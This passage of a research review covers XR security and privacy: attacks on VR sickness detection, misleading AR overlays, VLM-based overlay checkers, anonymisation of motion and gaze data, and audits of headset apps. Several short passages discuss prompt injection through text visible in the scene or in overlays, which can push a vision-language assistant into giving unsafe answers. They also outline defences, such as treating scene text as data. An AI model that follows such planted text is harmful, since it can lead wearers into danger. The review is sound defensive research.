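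The difference in discomfort is large, but some details of the experiment are unclear. The paper describes a two-minute attack and a ten-minute ride. If discomfort had returned to normal right after the attack, it would have had to average nearly 17 on a 10-point scale during those two minutes. So either people stayed uncomfortable long afterwards or the reported average covers only part of the ride. The defence discards altered readings and relies on the rest, so it is unclear how it would choose the right protection if an attacker replaced every reading.

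The attacker needs access to the headset, the cloud server or the connection between them, and an attacker with that access has simpler ways to make someone ill. Kundu and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on the graphics processor and the network made people ill. Protecting the sickness detector is therefore worthwhile only as part of protecting the whole system.

### Steering people through the display

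An attacker can also mislead the wearer without interfering with the AI, by moving the virtual surroundings. In the "human joystick" attack of Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy, described by Kundu and colleagues, this makes wearers walk into real objects and walls. It can work because someone in a closed headset judges their position from the virtual scene. If the scene drifts by 2 centimetres a second and the wearer keeps walking to stay in its centre, they will have moved 2.4 metres after two minutes. The headset's boundary warning should appear before they reach a wall, so the attacker also has to shift or hide the warning.

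Perceptual manipulation is a broader term for changing what someone sees, hears or feels through a headset to influence their judgement. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and others in which such attacks changed people's judgements. This problem differs from prompt injection because a better AI model would not help if the display is false.

In shared augmented reality, a false object can mislead several people at once. The attacks by Slocum and colleagues make it possible to move an arrow in the shared record. A wearer who asks a companion to confirm the direction will then get the same wrong answer, because both see the same arrow. Someone not wearing a headset would be a better check. Zhang and colleagues add that a malicious program could pass private data to other users by attaching it to a shared object. A shared system should therefore record who placed or changed each object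 and limit who may alter the objects people rely on for directions.

### AI that checks the overlays

To enforce its rules on what apps may display, Arya must identify which real objects matter. *ViDDAR* (Xiu, Scargill and Gorlatova, 2025) used a VLM to identify these objects from the scene. For example, a stop sign matters beside a road but not on a shop shelf. The system compares the raw camera image with the wearer's augmented view and looks for two kinds of harm.

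An overlay obstructs an important object if it covers at least a set share of that object's pixels. If the threshold were 50%, an arrow covering 1,200 of a stop sign's 2,000 pixels would count as an obstruction. The other kind of harm is information manipulation, where the overlay changes the apparent meaning of a real object. In one example, a virtual plant on top of a smart speaker makes the speaker look like a flowerpot, so the user might water it. Xiu and colleagues count this as manipulation only if the overlay lines up with the object, looks realistic and misrepresents something.

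The system detected obstruction with up to 92% accuracy in 533 milliseconds, and manipulation with up to 82% accuracy in 9.62 seconds. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover 75 centimetres before an obstruction warning and more than 13 metres before a manipulation warning. The obstruction check might be fast enough for a pedestrian some way from a kerb. The manipulation check is too slow for anyone moving, but could be useful for reviewing an app before release.

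Requiring realism also excludes crude but effective lies, such as a plain text label that marks an unlocked door as locked. Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied overlays of this kind in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*. They recorded 312 short videos through a Quest 3 in settings such as navigation, shopping and safety inspection. In half of them, two virtual items contradicted each other, such as text placing the toilets on the right and an arrow pointing left. Ten people checked how the videos were labelled. Eleven VLMs understood the contradictions reasonably well but still made errors, and combining accuracy with speed was difficult.

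A checker of this type catches an attack only if the true information is still in view. If the text and the arrow both point the wrong way, the checker has no contradiction to detect. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (2025) recommends comparing the augmented view with the raw scene, which would help if a real sign shows the right direction. The operating system is a better place for the checker than an ordinary app, which should probably not have both views. XR-Objects shows how pictures with overlays can carry hostile text to a model.

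A VLM that checks overlays has to read them, so it may be open to prompt injection. An attacker could write an overlay to mislead the VLM rather than the wearer. In *Toward Safe, Trustworthy and Realistic Augmented Reality User Experience*, Xiu (2025) plans to study attacks that combine several kinds of input and to adapt VLMs to run efficiently on AR devices. Faster checks would make warnings more useful but would not prevent prompt injection.

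### How often people would come to harm

None of these experiments counted attacks outside the laboratory. The chance that printed text harms a wearer depends on how often such text is in view, how often the wearer asks a relevant question, how often the model follows the text and how often the wearer acts on the answer. Li and colleagues measured only how often the model followed the text, using texts they had chosen for being effective. The 49% success rate on safety questions is therefore not an estimate of the share of wearers in danger.

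Attacks also differ greatly in how many people they can reach. A poster affects those who pass it, and its owner may take it down. A malicious library in a popular app could affect every user, and its author can profit from false prices or advertisements without injuring anyone. Commercial fraud through software therefore seems more likely to become common than sabotage beside staircases, though this is a judgement about motives rather than a research finding. Even rare attacks matter when a single wrong answer from the AI can cause a fall.

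### Designing for a model that is sometimes wrong

Glasses should treat visible text as information about the scene and never as an instruction from the wearer. One practical way to do this is for the assistant to say where its answer comes from. For example, "A paper notice says the floor is flat, but I can see steps" gives the wearer a reason to be careful. Li and colleagues did not count a wrong direction as a successful attack if the model attributed it to the text. The assistant could also answer twice, once with the text blurred and once with it visible, and warn the wearer if the answers differ. That roughly doubles the computation for each question, so it may be sensible only for questions about safety or directions.

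A stricter rule for hazards would let text in the scene add a warning but never remove one. A "wet floor" sign could then make the assistant more cautious, but no text could stop it from warning about visible stairs. Attackers could still use false warnings to make the assistant annoying or useless in a particular place. That is usually less harmful than leading someone onto stairs without warning, although a false warning could also send a person away from the only safe exit. For actions such as payments, the assistant should ask the wearer to confirm and show details from the payment system rather than from the scene.

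When a headset detects tampering, it needs a safe state that does not depend on the altered data. For example, if the sickness detector is unreliable, the wearer should be able to narrow the view or stop the motion with a button. The headset could also slow virtual movement by default whenever the readings look suspicious. This would make some games worse during a false alarm, but it would keep an attacker from turning off all protection at once.

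Wearers also need a view of their real surroundings that no app can block or redraw. On a closed headset, this means a physical control for passthrough and a room boundary that only the operating system can change. On transparent glasses, it means turning the display off. If the attacker controls the operating system, neither helps, and the wearer has to take the device off.

Blind wearers cannot check the assistant's answer by sight. They still need a cane, a guide dog or another person as an independent check, and the glasses should not be presented as a replacement.

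## Tests of protections for motion and gaze data

Defences for motion data aim to alter a user's movements, such as a tennis swing, so that other players can still follow them but a computer can no longer identify the user. Researchers test these defences by repeating an identification attack on the altered data and comparing its accuracy with that on unaltered data, which was 94.33% for Beat Saber. They also need to check whether people can still play, but fewer researchers do this.

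### Coarser, smoother and noisier data

The simplest defences remove detail from the data. Ibragimov and Ragan (2026), in *Why User Studies and Participant Experience Reporting Matter for VR Motion Privacy?*, compare three of these defences, which all replace the true position in each frame with a slightly wrong one.

Temporal downsampling keeps every Kth position and repeats it until the next one is due. At 90 frames a second with K = 9, an observer gets ten new positions a second instead of 90, and the avatar freezes and jumps. Smoothing replaces each position with the average of the latest K positions. With K = 9, those positions are four frames old on average, so a steadily moving hand trails by about 44 milliseconds and a flick of the wrist nearly disappears. Adding a new random number to each position makes the hand jitter. Software can also round positions to a coarse grid, such as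 the nearest 5 centimetres.

Privacy protections have had some success with gaze data. *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025) cites one experiment in which coarser and less frequent eye data made people harder to identify, and another in which people still enjoyed a virtual experience while the protection ran in real time.

Other researchers have tried withholding part of the motion data. In one early study, sending only rotations made people 75% less identifiable, and in another, sending velocities in place of positions cut identification accuracy by 57%. Neither result held up against a better attack. In *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization*, Nair and colleagues trained a neural network on more than three hours of movement from each of 500 BeatLeader players. The network identified the correct player from 98.12%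 of 30-second samples when given all 21 numbers per frame, and from 84.23% when given only one component of the left hand's rotation. Sending only velocities does not hide that component, because an attacker can add up the rotation speeds over time to recover the rotation.

Those 500 people had more recordings online than anyone else, so this result is close to the worst case. It still counts against any defence that disguises a few chosen measurements and passes on the rest unchanged.

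### Differential privacy, with a worked example

None of these methods says in advance how much an attacker can learn. Differential privacy does. A randomised method M satisfies it if, for any two sets of data D and D′ that differ in one entry, and for any set of results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

On a headset, the "data" may be one value, such as the wearer's height. The inequality then means that the probabilities of any two heights producing the same reported value differ by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise.

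The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale is the range of possible values divided by ε, and half of all errors are larger than 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the scale. If heights lie between 1.5 and 2.0 metres, for example, the scale is 0.5/ε metres.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the noise | 0.5 m | 0.1 m |
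| Median error | 0.35 m | 0.07 m |
| Limit on the factor e^ε | 2.7 | 148 |
| Attacker's certainty after one report, if 1.6 m and 1.8 m seemed equally likely before | 60% at most | 88% at most |

At ε = 5 a game would probably still be playable, but the attacker can usually tell a short person from a tall one. At ε = 1 the attacker learns little, but half the time the avatar is more than 35 centimetres too tall or too short. For someone 1.75 metres tall, about 61% of the reported heights at this setting would fall outside the range of possible heights.

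### MetaGuard gives the wearer a false body

The best-known attempt to make such protection usable is MetaGuard, a plugin for games built with the Unity engine. *Going Incognito in the Metaverse* presents it as an "incognito mode" for virtual reality. When a session starts, the plugin measures the player from one snapshot of the head, hands and floor. It then randomly picks a false height, arm span and other measurements, deletes the true ones and uses the false ones until the session ends.

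To avoid unrealistic values, MetaGuard draws from an adjusted Laplace distribution and redraws until the result lies within fixed bounds, which for height are 1.496 and 1.826 metres. If a player's actual measurement is outside the bounds, MetaGuard treats it as equal to the nearest bound, so a player who is 1.95 metres tall always appears at least 12 centimetres shorter.

MetaGuard hides a player's height by multiplying every head height by the same factor. To turn 1.70 metres into 1.60, it multiplies by 0.94, so a crouch at 85 centimetres becomes 80 and the floor stays where it is. Adding a fixed offset instead would reveal the offset when a player lay down on the floor, because the player would appear at a height equal to it. MetaGuard scales the reach of each arm in the same way, and hands that touch in reality still touch in the game.

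The software protects yes-or-no facts differently, by sometimes reporting a false answer. In the basic form of this method, it tosses a virtual coin and reports the true answer on heads. On tails, it tosses again and reports whichever answer the second coin gives. The reported answer is therefore true three times in four, and the player can deny any single answer. To report a false answer about left- or right-handedness, the software shows the player's avatar in mirror image, and the player then sees all the text in the virtual world backwards.

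#### Why the noise must not change with every frame

Drawing new noise for each frame weakens the protection, because an attacker can average the noise away. At ε = 1 the noise in the height example has a standard deviation of about 71 centimetres. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so at 90 frames a second it falls to about 7.5 centimetres after one second and about 1 centimetre after a minute of standing upright. The formal privacy guarantee also weakens, since the ε values of successive releases add up, and 5,400 frames at ε = 1 make a total of 5,400.

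Gaze data has the same weakness. The eye rests on one spot for a fraction of a second at a time, so neighbouring samples are nearly equal, and averaging them removes much of the noise added independently to each. Standard differential privacy is therefore vulnerable on correlated data such as gaze, and researchers have designed versions that account for the correlation.

With one fixed offset, a longer recording reveals nothing more about the true height. But an observer can use the false height to track the player until the offset changes. If an avatar with a certain height and reach leaves a poker room and one with the same measurements enters a support group ten minutes later, an observer can link the two. If the player mentions their name in either room, the observer can attach it to both visits.

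MetaGuard generates new false body measurements for each session, which prevents an attacker from linking sessions only if nothing else connects them. If an account name or IP address connects them, the attacker could average the false heights from many sessions to estimate the true height. A player who expects this can keep the same false measurements permanently, which makes the player easy to track across sessions but keeps the true measurements hidden.

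#### What MetaGuard achieved

MetaGuard offers three levels of privacy. Its designers replayed recordings from three earlier studies through each of them and repeated the original attacks.

| People correctly identified | No protection | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55,541 Beat Saber players | 94.33% | 15.59% | 6.10% | 2.19% |
| 511 museum visitors watching 360-degree video | 95% | 81.10% | 45.29% | 26.51% |
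| 30 escape-room players | 100% | 5.44% | 4.59% | 4.0% |

Attacks on the escape-room players' data were about as accurate as guessing, which would be right 3.3% of the time. Even at the software's highest setting, attacks on the museum visitors' data were far more accurate than guessing, which would be right 0.2% of the time. How well the software protects someone evidently depends a good deal on the activity and the attack.

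The formal guarantee is also weaker than the ε for a single measurement suggests. For height, ε is 5, 3 or 1 depending on the level, but MetaGuard protects several measurements at once, and their ε values add up to about 5 at the high level and over 30 at the low one. At an ε of 30, the limit is e^30, or about 10 trillion, which is too large to restrict anything in practice. The guarantee covers only the measurements on MetaGuard's list, which does not include how the player turns their wrists.

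### Masking the person and keeping the action

Deep motion masking, the defence that Nair and colleagues proposed after their one-number attack, does not rely on a list. It learns from examples which differences between recordings come from the action and which from the person, and changes only the latter. Training takes four steps:

1. One network compares pairs of recordings by different players and learns to tell whether both were playing the same Beat Saber level. It was right 99.4% of the time on new pairs. Half of this network then serves to summarise any movement as an action.
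2. A second network compares recordings of different levels and learns to tell whether the same person made both. It was right 92.8% of the time, and half of it summarises a movement as a person.
3. A third network, the anonymiser, receives a movement and 32 random numbers and produces a new movement. Training rewards it for leaving the action summary unchanged. The person summary should stay the same for as long as the random numbers do, and change when they change.
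4. A last network removes the jitter that the anonymiser tends to add.

The software draws 32 random numbers at the start of each session and keeps them, so the player appears to have one consistent, false way of moving until the next session. The anonymiser can work live because it uses only the latest 30 frames and no future ones. The calculation adds less than a millisecond of delay.

Nair and colleagues then compared masking with MetaGuard on the same 1,000 Beat Saber players. They used three attacks, each with an oblivious version trained on unaltered recordings and an adaptive version trained on first-session recordings altered by the defence being tested.

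| Attack | No protection | MetaGuard: oblivious | MetaGuard: adaptive | Masking: oblivious | Masking: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.3% | 57.4% | 79.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 91.0% | 67.0% | 84.3% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| New neural network | 96.5% | 81.3% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0.1% |

MetaGuard gave almost no protection against the best adaptive attack. The network learned to ignore the falsified measurements and identified people by the ones MetaGuard had left unchanged. The decision trees' result is harder to explain. They identified 67% of players even though the attack was not adapted to the defence, while the same method identified only 6.10% at the medium level in MetaGuard's own test. The new test had 55 times fewer candidates, which makes identification easier, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

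Masked recordings were also harder to spot than MetaGuard's. In an online study, 182 people, most of them experienced Beat Saber players, saw sets of four recordings and tried to pick out the altered one. They picked untouched recordings 18% of the time and masked ones only slightly more often. They picked MetaGuard's recordings nearly three times as often as masked ones. In a simulation of 1,000 games, masking moved the saber's cut by an average of 6.5 centimetres and changed the player's score by 0.7%.

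#### Doubts about masking

Masking has no formal guarantee. It was trained on recordings from a single game, because no other game has nearly enough of them, and it is unknown whether it would work in a virtual classroom. People can hardly tell a masked recording from a real one, but a simple classifier can almost every time. So if only one player in 100 used masking, a server could narrow a masked player's identity from 10,000 candidates to about 100.

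The 0.1% in the last column, which is the rate expected from guessing, also needs careful interpretation because Nair and colleagues trained the anonymiser against a network of the same design as that attack. The other two attacks did 10 to 35 times better than guessing.

They also assumed that the attacker could never link several masked sessions of the same person. An attacker with old, unprotected recordings from the leaderboard might not need to. The code is public, so the attacker could mask each old recording hundreds of times with different random numbers and train a network to find whatever the masking fails to change. The network might find nothing useful, but many BeatLeader players face this attack, and the 1,000-player test did not include it.

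### Protecting the eyes while the head gives the wearer away

If an attacker can identify 60% of wearers from gaze and 80% from head movement, a perfect defence for gaze data still leaves 80% identifiable from head movement. Head movement can also reveal where wearers are looking despite the defence, because people turn their heads towards things they want to look at for long.

In *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data*, Aziz and Komogortsev (2024) tested separate protections for gaze and movement data on recordings of 38 people. An attacker could get around the protection on gaze data by using head and hand movement, and the protection on movement data by using gaze. This is a practical risk on real devices because different teams may write the privacy settings for the eye tracker and the controllers.

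Protecting both streams works better, but it doesn't prevent identification. In *Toward Practical Privacy in XR*, Ibragimov, Wilson and colleagues tested four methods for eye data and ten for body data on datasets of up to 407 people. Changing the eye data alone helped moderately, and changing the body data helped much more. Within the limits the researchers set for live use, the best pairings cut identification from 80.3% to 26.3% in casual applications such as VRChat, and from 84.8% to 26.1% in competitive ones such as Beat Saber. Random guessing in a group of 407 would be right 0.25% of the time, so an attacker who is right 26% of the time has still learned a great deal.

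Changing the hardware does not guarantee privacy either. A lensless camera records a scrambled pattern of light instead of a picture of the eye, and software can work out the gaze direction from the pattern. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) found that the wearer's identity can still leak when the attacker knows how the camera scrambles the light and the scrambling stays the same from one recording to the next. Secret scrambling that differs from device to device might protect identity better, and the audit does not rule that out.

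Hiding a person's identity does not remove the health information in their movement data. Nair and colleagues argue that traits matter less once nobody can link them to a person, which is fair for strangers in a game. But an employer who issued the headset knows who is wearing it, and could draw conclusions from a slowing reaction time without an identification attack.

### People whose data train the models

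Motion data can also leak through an AI model trained on them. For example, a company may train a model on recordings from thousands of homes to improve hand tracking. The company, or anyone else who can use the finished model, may then be able to learn about the people recorded.

Federated learning keeps each user's recordings on their headset. The company sends the current model to each headset, which trains it briefly on its own data and returns only the changed parameters. The server averages these, giving more weight to headsets with more examples, and sends the new model back for another round. If one headset with 300 examples returns 0.8 for some parameter and another with 100 examples returns 0.4, the average is (300 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4) / 400 = 0.7.

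*Privacy Preservation in Artificial Intelligence and Extended Reality (AI-XR) Metaverses* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and Qadir, 2023) lists federated learning among the main protections for AI in XR, along with differential privacy and homomorphic encryption, which allows a server to calculate with data it cannot read. Federated learning does not protect the motion data that a multiplayer game must send during play. The model parameters that devices return may also reveal something about the recordings used to train them, so careful designers add noise or encryption to the parameters as well.

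A trained model can also leak information about the people in its training data. In a membership-inference attack, an attacker who already has some data about a person tries to find out whether that person's data was used to train the model. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so the attacker looks for this extra confidence. If the model was trained on patients with dementia, finding out that a person's data was used reveals their diagnosis.

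Differential privacy suits this problem well because it limits how much one person's data can change the result. During training, the software limits how far any one person's data can move the parameters and adds noise to the total. If a model is trained with ε = 1 for each person, any attacker who starts with even odds of guessing whether a person's data was used can be right at most 73% of the time. With ε = 5 the limit is 99.3%, so the guarantee provides almost no protection.

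The evidence from XR is thin. CPS-VO's *Mizzou Engineering Research Highlights Security and Privacy Risks of AI*, a short news item about a University of Missouri laboratory, reports that differential privacy cut the success of such attacks by over 50% without making the AI worse at its task. This result is hard to judge without ε and the attacks' success rates with and without differential privacy. In the usual test, half of the people are members, so guessing scores 50%. Cutting an accuracy of 90% by more than half would put it below guessing, so the laboratory presumably measured success in some other way.

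### How a weak test flatters a defence

A 2026 review by Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues covers 134 papers, 50 of them on defences. Of these 50, 26 tested defences only against oblivious attackers, 11 only against adaptive attackers, and five against both. The other eight reported neither kind of test.

Testing a defence against an oblivious attacker, one whose model was not trained on protected data, makes the defence look stronger than it is, because almost any change to the data lowers that model's accuracy. The neural network's success rate against MetaGuard rose from 81.3% to 96.3% once the attacker had trained it on protected data. A real attacker can usually download the defence and do the same. Testing only adaptive attackers, which do train on protected data, is better than testing only oblivious ones, but it can also mislead. Against masking, the adaptive attack had a success rate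 of 0.1%, and the oblivious version of the same attack did better.

The number of people varied from four to 56,082, with a median of 61. A large group can make a defence look stronger than it is by lowering the attacker's score. Against MetaGuard at the high level, the attack scored 2.19%, which is about 1,200 times the 0.0018% expected from guessing among 55,541 players. A small group raises the attacker's score, but it also makes the defence look stronger than it is, because 20 people supply too little data to train a strong attack. Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues recommend reporting results for several group sizes, such as 50, 100 and 150 people drawn from the same data. In the collection, only Lohr and colleagues' gaze study had done that.

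Defences that act on the body or the live stream change what people experience, yet only 10 of the 30 papers on them included a user study. The others mostly reported how far the altered movement was from the original, or how long the calculation took. Ibragimov and Ragan tested whether that distance is a fair substitute for a user study. They showed 286 people Beat Saber recordings altered by noise, smoothing or temporal downsampling, with average deviations from 1 to 11 centimetres, and asked whether they would accept each one.

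Distance explained 0.8% of the variation in each person's acceptance, while their own ratings of accuracy, timing, remaining risk and trust explained 37.5%. This comparison slightly favours the ratings, because someone who has just said that they trust a system is likely to say on the same form that they would use it. The participants were also mostly computer science students, and they watched recordings of somebody else rather than playing with a lagging hand themselves. Even so, 0.8% is so little that results reported only in centimetres reveal almost nothing about whether people would accept a defence. Earlier work by Wilson and others, with 18 people, is consistent with this, since stronger noise harmed usability more than stronger smoothing did.

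The defences also concentrate on a few problems. Forty-two of the 50 papers try to prevent recognition, and only one deals with mental or emotional states. Twenty-eight protect eye movement, and two protect the face. No attack paper in the review combined data from the eyes, head, hands, face and full body, so even defences that do well in these tests have not been tested against an attacker with everything a modern headset records. Only 18 of the 50 papers came with public code or data, so outsiders cannot try a better attack on most of the rest.

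In a convincing test, the attacker would have the defence's code, every stream the device sends out and as many old recordings as a real attacker could find. The test would report the attacker's success rate for several group sizes, alongside the rate expected from guessing. Participants would also use the defence live for long enough to find out whether it annoys them. None of the defences described here has passed such a test.

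### What could go into use now

Beat Saber leaderboards, at least, should not wait for such a test before protecting players' recordings. A leaderboard needs the original recording to check for cheating, but visitors to the site do not. Ibragimov and Ragan describe an arrangement in which the leaderboard verifies the score, alters the recording and publishes only the altered copy. Players don't have to install anything. Because the recording is altered after the game, players' in-game hands do not lag, and the leaderboard can use slower, stronger methods.

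Masking suits this use well. It was trained on this kind of recording, and it cut identification from over 90% to below 4% in the one direct comparison. If somebody later breaks it, the players are no worse off than they are today. However, players have to trust the leaderboard with the original recordings, and fans who study the best players' technique would see movements that are off by several centimetres. Masking also doesn't protect recordings that others have already downloaded.

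The choice is less clear for live use in social applications. At 90 frames a second, a delay of under a millisecond fits easily into the 11 milliseconds between frames, and an error of 6.5 centimetres hardly matters in conversation. MetaGuard's scaling needs only a few multiplications per frame, but its optional protection against locating the player delays messages by 25 to 50 milliseconds. People don't notice that delay in a chat, though it could decide a fencing match. Nobody has trained masking on conversation, which is the obstacle to using it in these applications.

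MetaGuard works as an add-on because people can modify virtual reality programs on a desktop computer. They generally cannot do so on a standalone headset, so the headset's maker would have to build the protection in. This would have one advantage, because a defence in the operating system could also keep the original movement data from the game itself, which an add-on inside the game cannot do.

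An error of 6.5 centimetres is far too large for surgery, remote control of machinery or competitive play. For these uses, Nair and colleagues suggest showing other people a masked avatar and sending the exact movements only to a protected part of a processor, or to several computers that calculate a result together without any of them seeing the input. They left this protected processing for others to build.

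## Audits of headset apps and platforms

Auditors of headset apps check whether software that people can install today sends data off the headset that the developer has not disclosed. They either run an app and read its network traffic, or extract and read its code. Reading traffic misses whatever the app does on screens the tester never opens, and reading code turns up functions that may never run.

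### Oculus apps in 2021

*OVRseen* (Trimananda, Le and colleagues, 2021), the first large audit, is now mainly of historical interest. It tested 140 popular apps on a Quest 2 in March and April 2021, when Meta was still called Facebook and its headset platform was called Oculus.

The apps encrypted their traffic, so to read it the researchers installed a program on the headset that posed as each app's server and received everything the app sent. An app normally refuses such a connection because it checks the server's certificate, a file that proves the server's identity. The researchers therefore unpacked each app, inserted a tool called Frida and repacked the app. Frida changed the result of each certificate check to "valid". Games made with the Unity engine no longer contained the name of the checking function, so the researchers found the function by its characteristic sequence of bytes.

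They then played each app for seven minutes and recorded 1,135 data flows in total, each a combination of an app, a type of data and a destination. Half of the apps sent data to third parties, meaning companies other than the app's developer and Facebook.

| Data sent to third parties | Apps, out of 140 |
|---|---|
| User ID | 65 |
| Details of the hardware | 65 |
| Device ID | 64 |
| Size of the play area | 40 |
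| Movement | 24 |
| Distance between the pupils | 16 |
| Email address | 5 |

Language-processing software compared each data flow with the app's privacy policy. It classified 776 flows, or 68%, as undisclosed or contradicted, and nearly all of these were missing from the policies. Of the other 359, it classified 309 as disclosed only vaguely, for example as "personal information" when the app sent an email address. Thirty-eight apps had no valid policy in English.

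The 68% figure depends heavily on which companies' policies are counted. Unity, whose engine collects usage statistics for developers, received two thirds of all flows. When Trimananda and colleagues also counted Unity's and Oculus's own policies, 74% of the flows were properly disclosed. Most of this collection was documented somewhere, but a player would have had to know which engine the game used and read that company's policy too. A manual check also found that, in apps with a policy, 23% of the flows the software had flagged were in fact disclosed.

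The study also found that 69% of data flows served purposes unrelated to an app's core functions, but this figure is based on only 224 of the 1,135 flows. The researchers could assign a purpose only to those 224, all of which were disclosed. The purposes of the undisclosed flows, which matter more, remained unknown.

### Software that presses every button

Playing 140 apps by hand for seven minutes each takes over 16 hours, and a tester may never reach the screen that sends the most data. Standard Android testing tools are little help. Android Monkey, for example, taps random points on a flat screen, but the buttons in a virtual room may be behind the player.

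*AUTOVR* (Kim, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) automates the exploration of Unity apps. While an app runs, the Unity engine keeps a list of the objects in the current scene. AutoVR reads this list, finds the function attached to each button and calls it directly, wherever the button is. It also moves objects into one another, because walking through a door or touching a rock can trigger an event in a game. Pressing one button may make others disappear, so AutoVR reloads the scene and tries another route until it finds no new events. In a test app with 33 events, AutoVR triggered all of them and Monkey triggered three.

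The researchers then ran both tools on 366 apps from Meta's store and SideQuest, a store for early and experimental apps. AutoVR found 390 distinct exposures of sensitive data, and Monkey found 117. The most common item was the version of Unity the app used, so "sensitive" is a broad term here. User and device IDs, which can link a player's activity across apps, were also common.

Automation is better at reaching screens that would otherwise go unopened than at judging the data an app sends. In one case, the email address and password in the traffic belonged to the developer, which may well be a security problem for the developer but is not a privacy problem for the player. Kim and colleagues also stress that a data flow is not in itself a violation, because the developer may have disclosed it. Only 158 of the 366 apps had a privacy policy to check.

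Paid apps seemed to expose much less data than free ones. However, many paid apps encrypted their data a second time inside the ordinary encrypted connection, so the researchers could not read it or tell whether it was sensitive.

### The code of apps in Meta's store

*An Empirical Study on Oculus Virtual Reality Applications* (Guo, Dai and colleagues, 2024) examined the code of 500 popular apps from Meta's official store and SideQuest. In 44.4% of them, the code called functions that use biometric data, such as hand or face tracking, but the manifest, the file that lists an Android app's permission requests, did not include the matching permission. Those calls should return nothing if the headset enforces its permissions, and some may be left over from a developer's toolkit. More seriously, 55.2% of the apps had no privacy policy, and 37.2% generated random numbers in a predictable way,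 which can make secrets such as virtual room passwords guessable.

*A Multi-Store Privacy Measurement of Virtual Reality App Ecosystem* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 6,565 apps in five stores. Meta's store did better than most, with nearly all of its apps linking to a privacy policy, compared with about 9% on HTC's Viveport and 11% on PlayStation. But more than a fifth of the policies in Meta's store were under 100 words, and 19% were not specific to virtual reality. *VPVet* (2024) covered 11,923 apps and also found widespread disregard for privacy.

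Yan and colleagues searched the code of 802 free apps for functions that read the body, face, eyes or hands, then checked whether the developer had declared this in the app's privacy policy. The code and policy did not match in 17.5% of 365 Quest apps and 18.3% of 437 apps for Pico, a rival headset that also runs a version of Android. These rates are approximate because the software misread three of the 20 policies that the researchers checked by hand. The researchers claim in the abstract that one third of apps fail to declare sensitive data, but these results do not support that figure.

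The figures for undisclosed collection in 2021 (68%) and 2025 (18%) measure different things, so they are not evidence of a decline. The 2021 figure is a share of data flows and includes device IDs and software versions. The 2025 figure is a share of apps and covers only bodily data, which the code might read without transmitting it.

### A mannequin wearing a Vision Pro

Apple's Vision Pro is harder to audit because outsiders cannot get full control of its operating system and it has no interface for automated testing. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) put the headset on a make-up artist's practice head. A small circuit board emulated a Bluetooth mouse and keyboard, and motors pressed the headset's physical buttons. The researchers mirrored the display to a laptop, and image-recognition software identified what to click next.

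One audit tested 324 free apps for 20 minutes each and compared their traffic with three documents: the privacy policy, the privacy label on the app's store page, and a privacy manifest that Apple's reviewers can check automatically. It found that 188 apps had at least one undisclosed or wrongly disclosed data flow, which is 58% of all the apps and 76% of the 247 that sent any data. Sixty-four apps sent data even though their developers had declared on the label that they did not collect it.

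The total of 3,452 violations overstates the number of separate problems, since one undisclosed item can count against all three documents. Some of the classifications are also disputable. The researchers contacted 119 developers. Ten replied, and four of them contested the findings. One argued that a token recording which advertisement led to a download was not a permanent device ID. Two developers agreed to improve their disclosures, and Apple reproduced the findings.

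Most of the undisclosed data went to outside companies that provide analytics or handle subscriptions. Developers add these companies' code to their apps and may not know everything it sends. The data were mostly device details, identifiers and usage records, much as on a phone. But Xiong and colleagues point out that such details make it easier to link one person's activity across apps, because relatively few people own a Vision Pro.

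No app sent raw sensor data, and only 46 of the 3,452 violations involved data types specific to the Vision Pro. Xiong and colleagues take this as evidence that Apple's restrictions work.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Apps can get the most sensitive data only in fully immersive scenes, which the automated tester could not explore. The researchers tried such scenes by hand in four apps and saw no traffic. Even if half of all immersive apps sent data from these scenes, there would be a one-in-16 chance that four apps picked at random all sent none. A mannequin also has no hands to track and no moving eyes, so an app that recorded hand movements would have had nothing to record.

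### Access to gaze, hands, rooms and cameras

Apple says that gaze data and the room mesh stay on the Vision Pro, and that visionOS apps receive only what the wearer selected. Apps need permission to access hand-tracking data or, in fully immersive scenes, data about the surroundings. Xiong and colleagues examined the code of 374 Vision Pro apps and found 54 that declared they might use such sensors.

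Meta's Quest headsets run Horizon OS, which is based on Android. An Android app must declare in its manifest the protected data it will access and get the user's consent. Meta has added its own permissions for tracking the hands, face and eyes. On Quest models with eye tracking, an app with permission can therefore receive the direction of gaze itself. Pico's system works in a similar way.

Wearers may not find out about these requests until the headset prompts them. When Yan and colleagues collected their data, Meta's store did not require developers to list permissions on an app's page. Pico's store did, but 7.2% of its apps requested at least one permission that the page didn't list, in some cases camera access. *VR ProfiLens* (2026) examined 20 popular apps and found more transparency and better permission controls on Meta's Quest than on SteamVR, a store for headsets connected to a computer.

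Much less is known about Quest apps' access to room data and camera images. In 2021, 40 apps sent the size of the play area to Unity. Yan and colleagues' code analysis covered only data about the body, face, eyes and hands, so it does not show how many newer apps read a map of the room or the camera images.

None of these audits included Android XR, the system on Samsung's Galaxy XR. It is also a version of Android, so its apps presumably must also declare the permissions they need and then ask the user for them. This does not settle more important details, such as whether an app with permission gets the full path of the gaze or a coarser version, and whether the same consent covers camera images and the shape of the room.

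### Withholding the data or asking for consent

These rules reflect two views of how a platform should protect wearers: it should keep the raw data and pass on only what an app needs, such as the item selected, or it should let developers get the data if the wearer agrees.

There is a strong case for withholding raw data from any app that can work without it. A menu works just as well if it receives only the chosen button, and an app cannot leak gaze data it never received. Withholding the data also means wearers don't have to judge a request they can hardly be expected to understand. Someone who allows eye tracking so that an avatar can blink has probably not considered that the same data can identify them. The audits show that the developers who would have to explain this to wearers often do not know what their own apps send.

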